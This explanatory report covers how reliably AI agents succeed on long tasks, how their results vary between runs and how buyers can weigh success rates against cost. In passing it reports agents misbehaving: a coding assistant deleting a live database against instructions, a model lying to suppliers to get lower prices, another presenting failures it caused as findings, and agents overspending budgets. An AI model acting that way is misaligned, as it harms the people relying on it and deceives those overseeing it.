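In the main results, "longer" means over 30 minutes and "shorter" means under 30 minutes.

The meltdown onset point is the first step at which an agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly. The detector calculates the entropy of the last five tool calls, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool *i*. A meltdown begins when H rises above 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

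These are the results in the simpler harness. The column "VAF from averages" is calculated from the two success rates alone, as explained below.

| Model | Success, under 30 minutes | Success, over 30 minutes | VAF | VAF from averages | Meltdown rate, longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 | 4% |
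| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0% |

Every model did worse on the longer tasks, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of work. From the shortest group of tasks to the longest, the average graceful degradation score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human time is only a rough guide to how long a task is for an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

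Individual models were also weak in different areas. On tasks over 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68% of web research runs and 12% of software runs. GLM-4.5 Air succeeded in 91% of document processing runs but only 50% of web research runs.

The second harness gave agents a notepad to write in, which the model reread at every step. It didn't help any of the ten models on the longer tasks, and it lowered four models' graceful degradation scores by 0.06 or more.

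### Variance is highest at a 50% success rate

The four models that succeed most often on long tasks also have the four highest variance amplification factors. Most of this pattern follows from simple arithmetic, but Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability, and advise choosing models that combine it with a high success rate on long tasks.

When a model's success rate falls on longer tasks, the variance of a pass-or-fail result rises if the rate moves towards 50% and falls if it moves away. A result that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and zero when success or failure is certain. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 94% on shorter tasks to 83% on longer ones, which raises p(1 − p) from 0.06 to 0.14. Llama 3.1 8B lost a similar number of points, falling from 18% to 5%, but this lowers p(1 − p)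 from 0.15 to 0.05.

The "VAF from averages" column divides p(1 − p) on longer tasks by p(1 − p) on shorter ones. The result is within about 0.13 of the published factor for seven of the ten models and separates the same top four from the other six, so the averages alone can explain the split.

A rising average can therefore raise the variance by itself. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% on long tasks nearly triples its variance, and a further improvement to 90% returns the variance to its original level. Preferring a high factor can also lead to the wrong choice. An agent that solved 95% of tasks at every length would have a factor of about 1, yet it would be a better choice than any model in the table.

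We can also learn little from the factor about how much repeated runs of the same task vary, because it measures variation between tasks. An agent that always solved the same 83% of long tasks and never solved the rest would have high variance between tasks, even though repeating a task would always give the same result.

### What the meltdown detector picks up

DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks and also the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that capable models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead to meltdowns.

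A simpler possible explanation is that the detector flags normal work. With five tool calls, the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits only if the agent has used at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests can therefore trigger the detector while working correctly. An agent stuck on the same tool has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses one of the most common kinds of breakdown. Khanal and colleagues have not yet published a check of the detector against hand-labelled runs.

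Long runs do break down, as they did in Vending-Bench. But the 19% may mostly be runs with varied tool use, so it is a poor reason to reject a model.

### Princeton's five runs per task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured consistency between runs more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in 2026.

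If a share *p* of the five runs succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when all five runs agree and approaches 0 as they split evenly. (A mistake in the preprint's formula gave a zero to every task whose runs weren't unanimous, so older published scores are too low.)

Average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. This implies that two runs of the same task ended differently between 8% and 28% of the time. That percentage is also the gap between pass@2 and pass^2, because only pass@2 counts tasks where just one run succeeds.

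This consistency score is lowest at a 50% success rate, where the variance is highest, since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 17% of tasks and scored 0.80, while an agent that solved 50% scored 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models are probably consistent partly because they repeatedly fail the same tasks.

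Comparing consistency is fairer between agents of equal accuracy. Two agents on the tracker each solved about 79% of tasks, with consistency scores of 0.87 and 0.81, so two runs of the same task disagreed about 8% of the time for the first agent and 12% for the second. The difference is modest, but it matters to someone running thousands of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure when an agent is less than 100% accurate. They accept the objection that a perfectly accurate agent doesn't need one, because it is also perfectly consistent. If a less accurate agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, which isn't possible when the failures change from run to run.

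The newest models were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA. On τ-bench, reliability improved slightly. The overall reliability score averages how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with faults and reworded requests, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success.

Effort also varied between runs. The tracker's resource consistency score is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean. Scores between 0.68 and 0.81 correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 21% to 39% of the mean, a range that includes the 30% Smékal found for coding costs. For most models, effort became less predictable on harder questions, and Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions on them.

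From run to run, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. The tracker scores similarity at 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. Part of this gap is built into the measures, because two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but the reverse isn't true. For example, if one run goes search, read, search, read and another goes search, search, read, read, the mix is identical but the sequence scores only 0.5. The finding matters most to people who audit what an agent did, since two runs may reach correct results by taking actions in a different order.

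### Why long runs drift apart

Two runs of a coding task usually diverge within the first 1% of their text, mostly without consequence. A longer task gives a small difference more time to grow into a different plan. Early choices can also limit later ones. For example, an agent that spends most of its simulated cash on stock that doesn't sell can't buy better stock the following week.

Some actions can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If an agent makes a mistake like that in one run out of twenty, the other nineteen may look nearly identical, but the twentieth is a disaster however well the agent works afterwards.

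Agents also stick to mistaken accounts of what has happened. Once an agent has wrongly written that a delivery has arrived, it rereads that claim at every later step and may explain away evidence against it. Khanal and colleagues think that agents tend to persist in such errors. They cite GLM-4.5 Air, which stopped before completing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. That could equally mean that the first part of a long task is harder.

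Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether models do worse on the same steps when those steps are part of a longer task. The task was a chain of small calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step chain. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to 96 steps.

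In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models answered in a single reply without tools, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. Still, the result suggests a practical remedy: giving an agent only the material it needs for the part of the task it is working on.

### The constant-hazard model

METR, a research organisation, summarises an agent by its time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for other lengths. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so that the risk of failure (the hazard) is the same in every minute. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

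success rate at length *t* = 0.5^(t/h),

where *h* is the time horizon. An agent with a 50% success rate at one hour has 25% at two hours and 6% at four. To reach 80%, its tasks must be about a third as long, or 19 minutes. To reach 99%, they must take no more than 52 seconds.

The rule treats every failure as final, but agents often notice a failed test and repair the code. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, 37% of runs finish without one. If the agent catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, about 90% of runs succeed. A constant recovery rate lowers the hazard but doesn't change the shape of the curve. The shape changes if recovery gets easier or harder as the run goes on.

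In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate at length *t* = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

With *k* = 1 this is the constant-hazard model, and with *k* below 1 the hazard falls over time. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a one-hour horizon, the three versions give:

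| Task length | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A constant hazard also fits the data from Khanal and colleagues badly. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of tasks lasting up to five minutes. With a constant hazard per minute, it would have succeeded on at most 18% of tasks lasting two hours or more, but it succeeded on about 80%.

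Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, although eight of their ten models did better than that prediction. They assume that tasks in the third length group have four times as many steps as those in the first, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate to the fourth power. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which was predicted to reach 33% but reached 22%. They attribute the shortfall to errors that come in clusters, but clustering should raise the success rate, because more runs have no errors when most errors fall in the same few runs.

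Zhao points out that even a good fit to METR's curve can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Every task has a constant hazard, yet the average success rate is 45% at one hour, 36% at two and 25% at four. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give 20% at two and 4% at four. The average hazard seems to fall because most hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones.

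Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row as to succeed once on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. According to Zhao, researchers who calculated it from METR's runs found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, that points to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

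This reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, which was not true of Zhao's calculation chains. So it remains unknown whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. The choice of curve may not matter much when ranking models. The constant-hazard curve and METR's curve agreed closely on the mathematical programming puzzles in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026).

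METR's own curve and the one with *k* fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. A 99% horizon extrapolated from a 50% one therefore depends too heavily on the choice of curve to be worth quoting.

### The "hot mess" research

When an agent fails, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason for longer. They split a model's error into two parts:

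error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all 30 attempts scores 0, and one whose errors average out completely scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more incoherent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

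Longer reasoning does not necessarily cause scattered errors. A model may reason longer in a particular attempt because it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. The measure itself may explain some of this. For a single pass-or-fail test with success rate *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is *p*. If a model improves from never passing a hard test to passing it 40% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.4. The finding about longer reasoning is harder to explain this way, because success rates were lower or similar where reasoning was longer.

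Scattered errors are easier to correct than consistent ones. When the researchers averaged several o4-mini answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over several attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, a post that LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written text, summarises the usual objection, that agreement between repeated answers reveals little about goals. Andon Labs' vending tests support this objection, because Claude Opus 5.5 told suppliers different lies in different runs, but always to get a lower price. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge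 that their tasks had clear right answers. They expect bias to make up more of the error as a model improves if developers train it towards a badly chosen target.

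## Choosing an agent from its average, spread and price

Suppose a company has a steady supply of similar jobs and can give them to either of two agents. Agent A succeeds in 60% of runs and costs $4 a run. Agent B succeeds in 85% of runs and costs $12 a run. (Both agents are invented, as are the details added below.) The better choice depends mostly on how much a failure costs and whether anyone notices it.

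### Failures that someone notices

If the company can spot every failure for free, and each retry is a fresh and independent attempt, it can rerun a job until it succeeds. With a success rate of *p*, this takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, so

cost per success = cost per run ÷ p.

That is $6.67 for A and $14.12 for B. The company could also limit A to two attempts, which would succeed 84% of the time, almost as often as one attempt with B, and cost $5.60 on average.

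Now suppose each job gets one attempt, nobody checks the result, and a failure later costs the company L dollars. The expected cost of a job is $4 + 0.4L with A and $12 + 0.15L with B. These are equal when L is $32, which is the $8 difference in price divided by the 0.25 difference in success rate.

| Cost of an undetected failure | Expected cost with A | Expected cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.00 | $12.00 |
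| $10 | $8.00 | $13.50 |
| $32 | $16.80 | $16.80 |
| $100 | $44.00 | $27.00 |
| $1,000 | $404.00 | $162.00 |

A is the better choice for code that comes with a good automatic test, while B is better for a customs form that nobody will check and where a mistake could lead to a fine.

These calculations assume the success rates are known. If A's 60% came from six successes in ten test runs, its true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and its cost per success could be from about $4.60 to $15.

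### Jobs of uneven difficulty

The simple formula underestimates the cost when some jobs are harder than others. Suppose A's 60% is the average of a 100% success rate on half of the jobs and 20% on the other half. Easy jobs then take one attempt and hard ones take five on average, so the average job takes three attempts instead of 1.67 and costs $12 instead of $6.67.

If the company gives every job one attempt and abandons the failures, it still pays $6.67 per success. Using that figure to budget for completing every job would be a mistake. If A always solved the same 60% of the jobs and never solved the rest, no budget would be enough to complete them all.

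A limit on the number of attempts keeps the bill under control:

| Attempts allowed | Jobs solved | Mean cost per job | Cost per success | Most that one job can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $4.00 | $6.67 | $4 |
| 2 | 68% | $5.60 | $8.24 | $8 |
| 3 | 74% | $6.88 | $9.25 | $12 |
| 5 | 84% | $8.72 | $10.43 | $20 |
| No limit | 100% | $12.00 | $12.00 | No limit |

The average cost per success understates the cost of retries because it includes the easy jobs, which succeed on the first attempt. After that only hard jobs are left, and each further success costs $4 ÷ 0.2, or $20. If a finished job is worth $15 to the company, the company should stop after one attempt, even though allowing five attempts would bring the average cost per success to only $10.43.

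Suppose B also succeeds on every easy job and has a 70% chance of succeeding on the hard ones. Finishing every job with B would then cost $14.57 per job, so A's cost advantage would shrink from $7.45 to $2.57. Starting with A and switching to B after a failure would cost $10.86, less than using either agent alone.

### Checking the work, and damage that stays done

Checks usually cost money. If a check costs V dollars per attempt and catches every failure, the cost per success is (cost per run + V) ÷ *p*. When all jobs are equally hard, A is cheaper until a check costs $15.20, which buys about 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. On the uneven jobs, A needs 3 attempts per job and B needs about 1.2, so A is cheaper only until a check costs $1.44. A person can't review much in under a minute and a half, so A is worth choosing for those jobs only if there is an automatic test.

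Checks also miss some failures. Suppose a free test rejects 80% of failures and never rejects good work, and that the jobs are equally hard. If the company retries each job until it passes the test, 12% of A's accepted work is still wrong, compared with 3% of B's. B is then the better choice if a missed mistake costs more than about $93, up from $32 without a test.

Some failures do damage before anyone can step in, such as an email that promises a customer the wrong price. A averages 0.67 failed attempts per success and B 0.18. If the company notices failures for free but each one does a fixed amount of damage, B becomes cheaper when that amount exceeds $15.20. (This matches the threshold for checks because in both cases the extra money goes on A's extra attempts.)

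A success rate also gives a harmless failure the same weight as a disaster. If one run of B in 400 deleted a database worth $10,000, the average damage would be $25 per run, twice the price of the run. A set of 100 test runs would miss the problem 78% of the time. As a rule of thumb, after *n* independent runs without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. After 500 such runs, that is 0.6%, or an average of $60 of damage per run in this example. Denying the agent permission to delete the database is far cheaper than running enough tests to show that it won't.

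### Many small jobs or one large one

Suppose B's bills average $12 per job, with a standard deviation of $12. Over 400 independent jobs, the expected total is $4,800 and its standard deviation is $12 × √400 = $240, or 5% of the expected total. Someone who pays for all 400 jobs can mostly ignore the spread and compare average costs.

With a single large run, there are no other runs to average out the variation in cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one run on MirrorCode, an Epoch benchmark, that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. If the standard deviation for such a run were as large as its average cost, the bill could easily be $1,000 or $5,000. For 217 runs of B, which would also cost about $2,600 in total, the standard deviation of the total would be about $177. A single run graded pass or fail also gives an all-or-nothing result, whereas B will succeed on about 340 of 400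 jobs, give or take 7.

Pooling works only for variation that differs from job to job. A model update, a price change or a bug in the harness affects every job at once. If the costs of any two jobs have a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the total = σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]),

where σ is the standard deviation for one job and *n* is the number of jobs. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation for 400 jobs rises from $240 to $1,535, or 32% of the total. Adding more jobs barely helps, since it would still be nearly 32% with a million. Five test runs on one afternoon won't reveal this kind of variation, but spreading them over several weeks may.

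A spending cap limits the cost of the most expensive runs. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) mentions that SWE-agent's developers stopped each run at $4. If the logarithms of B's costs follow a bell curve, about 5% of its runs cost more than $33 and 1% more than $59, so a cap of $60 would interrupt about one run in a hundred. But 400 runs could still cost up to $24,000 under that cap, so the company also needs a limit on the total. A limit of $5,400 would be ample if the jobs were independent, but with the correlation of 0.1, the total would exceed it about a third of the time.

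The harness has to enforce the caps, because agents can overspend a budget that appears only in their instructions.

### Frontiers, cost-of-pass and the price of an error

Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against cost and looking at the frontier, which consists of the agents that no alternative beats on both. They ran coding agents five times each on the 164 HumanEval problems and found that agents with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of almost 100. Retrying a model up to five times, at a gradually rising temperature, was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. LATS, one of the elaborate agents, cost over 50 times as much as retrying. The retries relied on example tests that came with every problem, so detecting failures added no cost. The method still applies, although the models are long out of date.

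Their frontier also includes mixtures of agents. Sending half the jobs to A and half to B gives a success rate of 72.5% at $8 a job. An agent that succeeded 70% of the time at $9 would therefore be off the frontier, even though neither A nor B is both cheaper and more accurate. This assumes the buyer has many jobs and cares only about the averages. The buyer also can't use the frontier to choose between A and B, since both are on it.

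Kapoor and colleagues also separate one-time costs from the cost of each run. On a question-answering benchmark, tuning the prompts in advance cut running costs by 53% with one model and 41% with another, and paid for itself after 1,350 tasks. Likewise, if a $1,000 automatic test lets the company use A instead of B on equally hard jobs, saving $7.45 per success, the test pays for itself after about 135 successes.

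*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for uneven difficulty by dividing cost by success rate for each problem separately, then averaging over the problems. For A, the easy jobs cost $4 and the hard ones $20, which gives the correct average of $12. The paper then takes the cheapest option for each problem, including a human expert. If an expert charged $15 a job, the cheapest option would be A for the easy jobs and the expert for the hard ones, at an average of $9.50.

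The company would have to know in advance which jobs are hard to achieve that $9.50. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, that someone can recognise a correct answer, and that experts are almost always right. An agent that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass, which is a further difficulty. With four test runs per job, A would fail all four on 41% of the hard jobs, and its cost-of-pass on those jobs would be infinite only because there were too few runs.

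The expert's fee caps these otherwise infinite costs, but it then makes up most of the cost for a weak model. On a set of competition maths problems, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with o3-mini, each backed up by an expert. A Llama attempt costs a few cents at most, so nearly all of the $15.33 is presumably the expert's pay. Reasoning models were the cheapest choice for these problems despite their higher prices per token.

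Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, convert everything into dollars:

total cost = bill + (price of delay × time) + (price of error × chance of error) + (price of abstention × chance of abstention).

The price of error is L in the example above, and an abstention is a run in which the agent gives no answer. The extra terms can change the choice. If A takes one hour and B takes three, and each hour of delay costs $5, the cost of an undetected failure at which B becomes the better choice rises from $32 to $72. If delay doesn't matter but A abstains in half of its failed runs, each of which then costs $10 to deal with, and B never abstains, the threshold is $120.

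Estimating the price of an error is the hard part. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They estimate that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of claims follow a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a claim is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or one in 1,500, which puts the price of an error at about $333. This covers only the cost to the doctor or the insurer, and the cost of a missed cancer to the patient is far higher.

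On difficult maths questions, they found that reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, assuming delay cost nothing. With delay priced at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. They conclude that buyers should usually take the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than running it. This advice is sensible when a question costs a cent or so to answer, but weaker for long tasks. In the laboratory prediction tests, GPT-6 Astra's highest effort setting cost $56 more per run than medium effort and scored no better, so on that evidence it would not be worth the extra money however much an error cost.

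### Longer tasks and falling prices

One argument holds that agents are bound to be uneconomic on long tasks. A longer run costs more and is also more likely to fail, so the cost per success rises on both counts, while a person's pay rises only in proportion to the time. Suppose that the figures for A and B are for jobs that take a person one hour, and that the cost of a run is proportional to the length of the job. The table gives the cost per success under the constant-hazard model and, for A, under the curve with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.6):

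| Length of job | A, constant hazard | B, constant hazard | A, falling hazard | Person at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $7 | $14 | $7 | $60 |
| 2 hours | $22 | $33 | $17 | $120 |
| 4 hours | $123 | $92 | $52 | $240 |
| 8 hours | $1,905 | $352 | $190 | $480 |

If the hazard rate is constant, A costs about a ninth as much as a person on a one-hour job and four times as much on an eight-hour job. B becomes cheaper than A at a little over three hours, so a price advantage on short tasks is a poor guide to costs on long ones.

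The steepness depends heavily on the curve. With a falling hazard, A is still cheaper than a person on an eight-hour job, and its cost per success is a tenth of the constant-hazard figure. The argument also assumes that every failure means starting over. If the company can split a four-hour job into four one-hour parts and check each part for free, A costs $27 instead of $123. Splitting works well for software with good tests, but badly for work whose mistakes appear only at the end.

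The usual reply is that prices are falling fast enough to solve the problem. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date.

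A 13-fold price cut would reduce A's constant-hazard cost on an eight-hour job from $1,905 to $147, well below the cost of a person. A 16-hour job costs about $227,000 per success, so price cuts at that yearly rate would take just over two years to bring it below the cost of a person. Better reliability helps even more on these jobs. If A's success rate on one-hour jobs rose to 85% and its price stayed the same, an eight-hour success would cost $117.

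Buyers of long tasks may not get these price cuts. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured the trend in several ways, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year, and prices adjusted for the quality of the models on sale fell by about 52% a year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

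Roodman's and Zhu's results are compatible. A buyer who needs the same job done every year and keeps switching to the cheapest model that can do it should get something like Roodman's price cuts. A buyer who moves to each new reasoning model may pay as much per task as before, for better work. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose answers may have leaked into training data moved the estimate by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline decline of 0.73. The ranking of the models hardly changed. None of these figures comes from repeated runs of day-long agent tasks, so a company can't use them to reliably predict whether long runs will be cheaper next year.

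### A minimum report

A published comparison should let readers redo these sums with their own costs of failure, checking and delay. Here is a filled-in example for A and B, on 100 tasks that take a person about an hour:

| Item | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | October release, tested November 2–27 | September release, tested November 2–27 |
| Harness and tools | Shared harness, command line, no internet | Same |
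| Effort setting | Medium | High |
| Spending cap per run | $60 | $60 |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks, 5 runs each | Same |
| How testers judged success | Hidden tests, then a human reviewer | Same |
| Runs discarded and repeated | 3, after outages | 5, after outages |
| Success rate | 60% (300 of 500) | 85% (425 of 500) |
| Standard error for these tasks | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error for new tasks | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
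| Tasks solved in all 5 runs | 50 | 58 |
| Tasks solved in at least 1 run | 84 | 100 |
| Mean cost per run | $4.00 | $12.00 |
| Median cost | $3.20 | $8.49 |
| 95th percentile of cost | $9.60 | $33 |
| Most expensive run | $24 | $60 |
| Standard deviation of cost, all runs | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Standard deviation of cost, repeats of one task | $1.20 | $3.60 |
| Runs that hit the cap | 0 | 5 |
| Cost per success | $6.67 | $14.12 |
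| Fresh input per run, at list price per million | 50,000 tokens at $2 | 25,000 tokens at $10 |
| Cached input | 8 million at $0.20 | 5 million at $1 |
| Cache writes | 560,000 at $2.50 | 300,000 at $12.50 |
| Output | 90,000 at $10 | 60,000 at $50 |
| Median time | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Failures that the agent admitted | 100 of 200 | 0 of 75 |
| Runs that did lasting damage | 0 | 0 |

The testers should also publish the result and cost of every run, which would allow a paired comparison. In this example, B leads by 25 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points for new tasks.

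B's lead is much smaller for a buyer who needs the same task to succeed every time, since B had only eight more tasks than A that succeeded in all five runs. Readers can use the token counts to recalculate costs when prices change, without running new tests. If B's provider cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.40, a run would cost $9 and a success $10.59.

The 1,000 runs in this comparison cost $8,000, not counting reviewers' pay. That is reasonable for a benchmark that thousands of people will read, but a company with 400 jobs would spend $4,800 if it skipped the test and gave them all to B. It would do better to try both agents twice on 20 of its own jobs, for $640. This smaller test would detect a difference as large as the one in this comparison about three times in four.

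### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

A company's own jobs may also be harder to finish than benchmark tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work in November. None met the standard that Epoch applies to its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record with its score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

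An earlier round in October helps explain how a model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Yet if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

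Both results are possible because a job counts as finished only if it meets all of its requirements. If a job has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, the agent meets all ten about 1% of the time. To finish 60% of such jobs, it would need to meet each requirement 95% of the time.

Some of the mistakes would also have been easy to miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader would need to know the subject to catch that, so checking the work might cost far more than running the agent.

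The trial is small, and all its tasks come from one research group. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore still hard for agents, which makes a result of "none" more likely.

Work that falls short can still save money. Hong and colleagues note that the output can be useful, but someone has to find and fix each mistake. If an hour-long job costs $60 when a person does it from scratch, a draft from A is worth buying if it saves that person more than four minutes, and a draft from B if it saves more than twelve. B is the better buy if its drafts take at least eight minutes less to correct. A company can measure the difference by timing corrections on a few of its own jobs.
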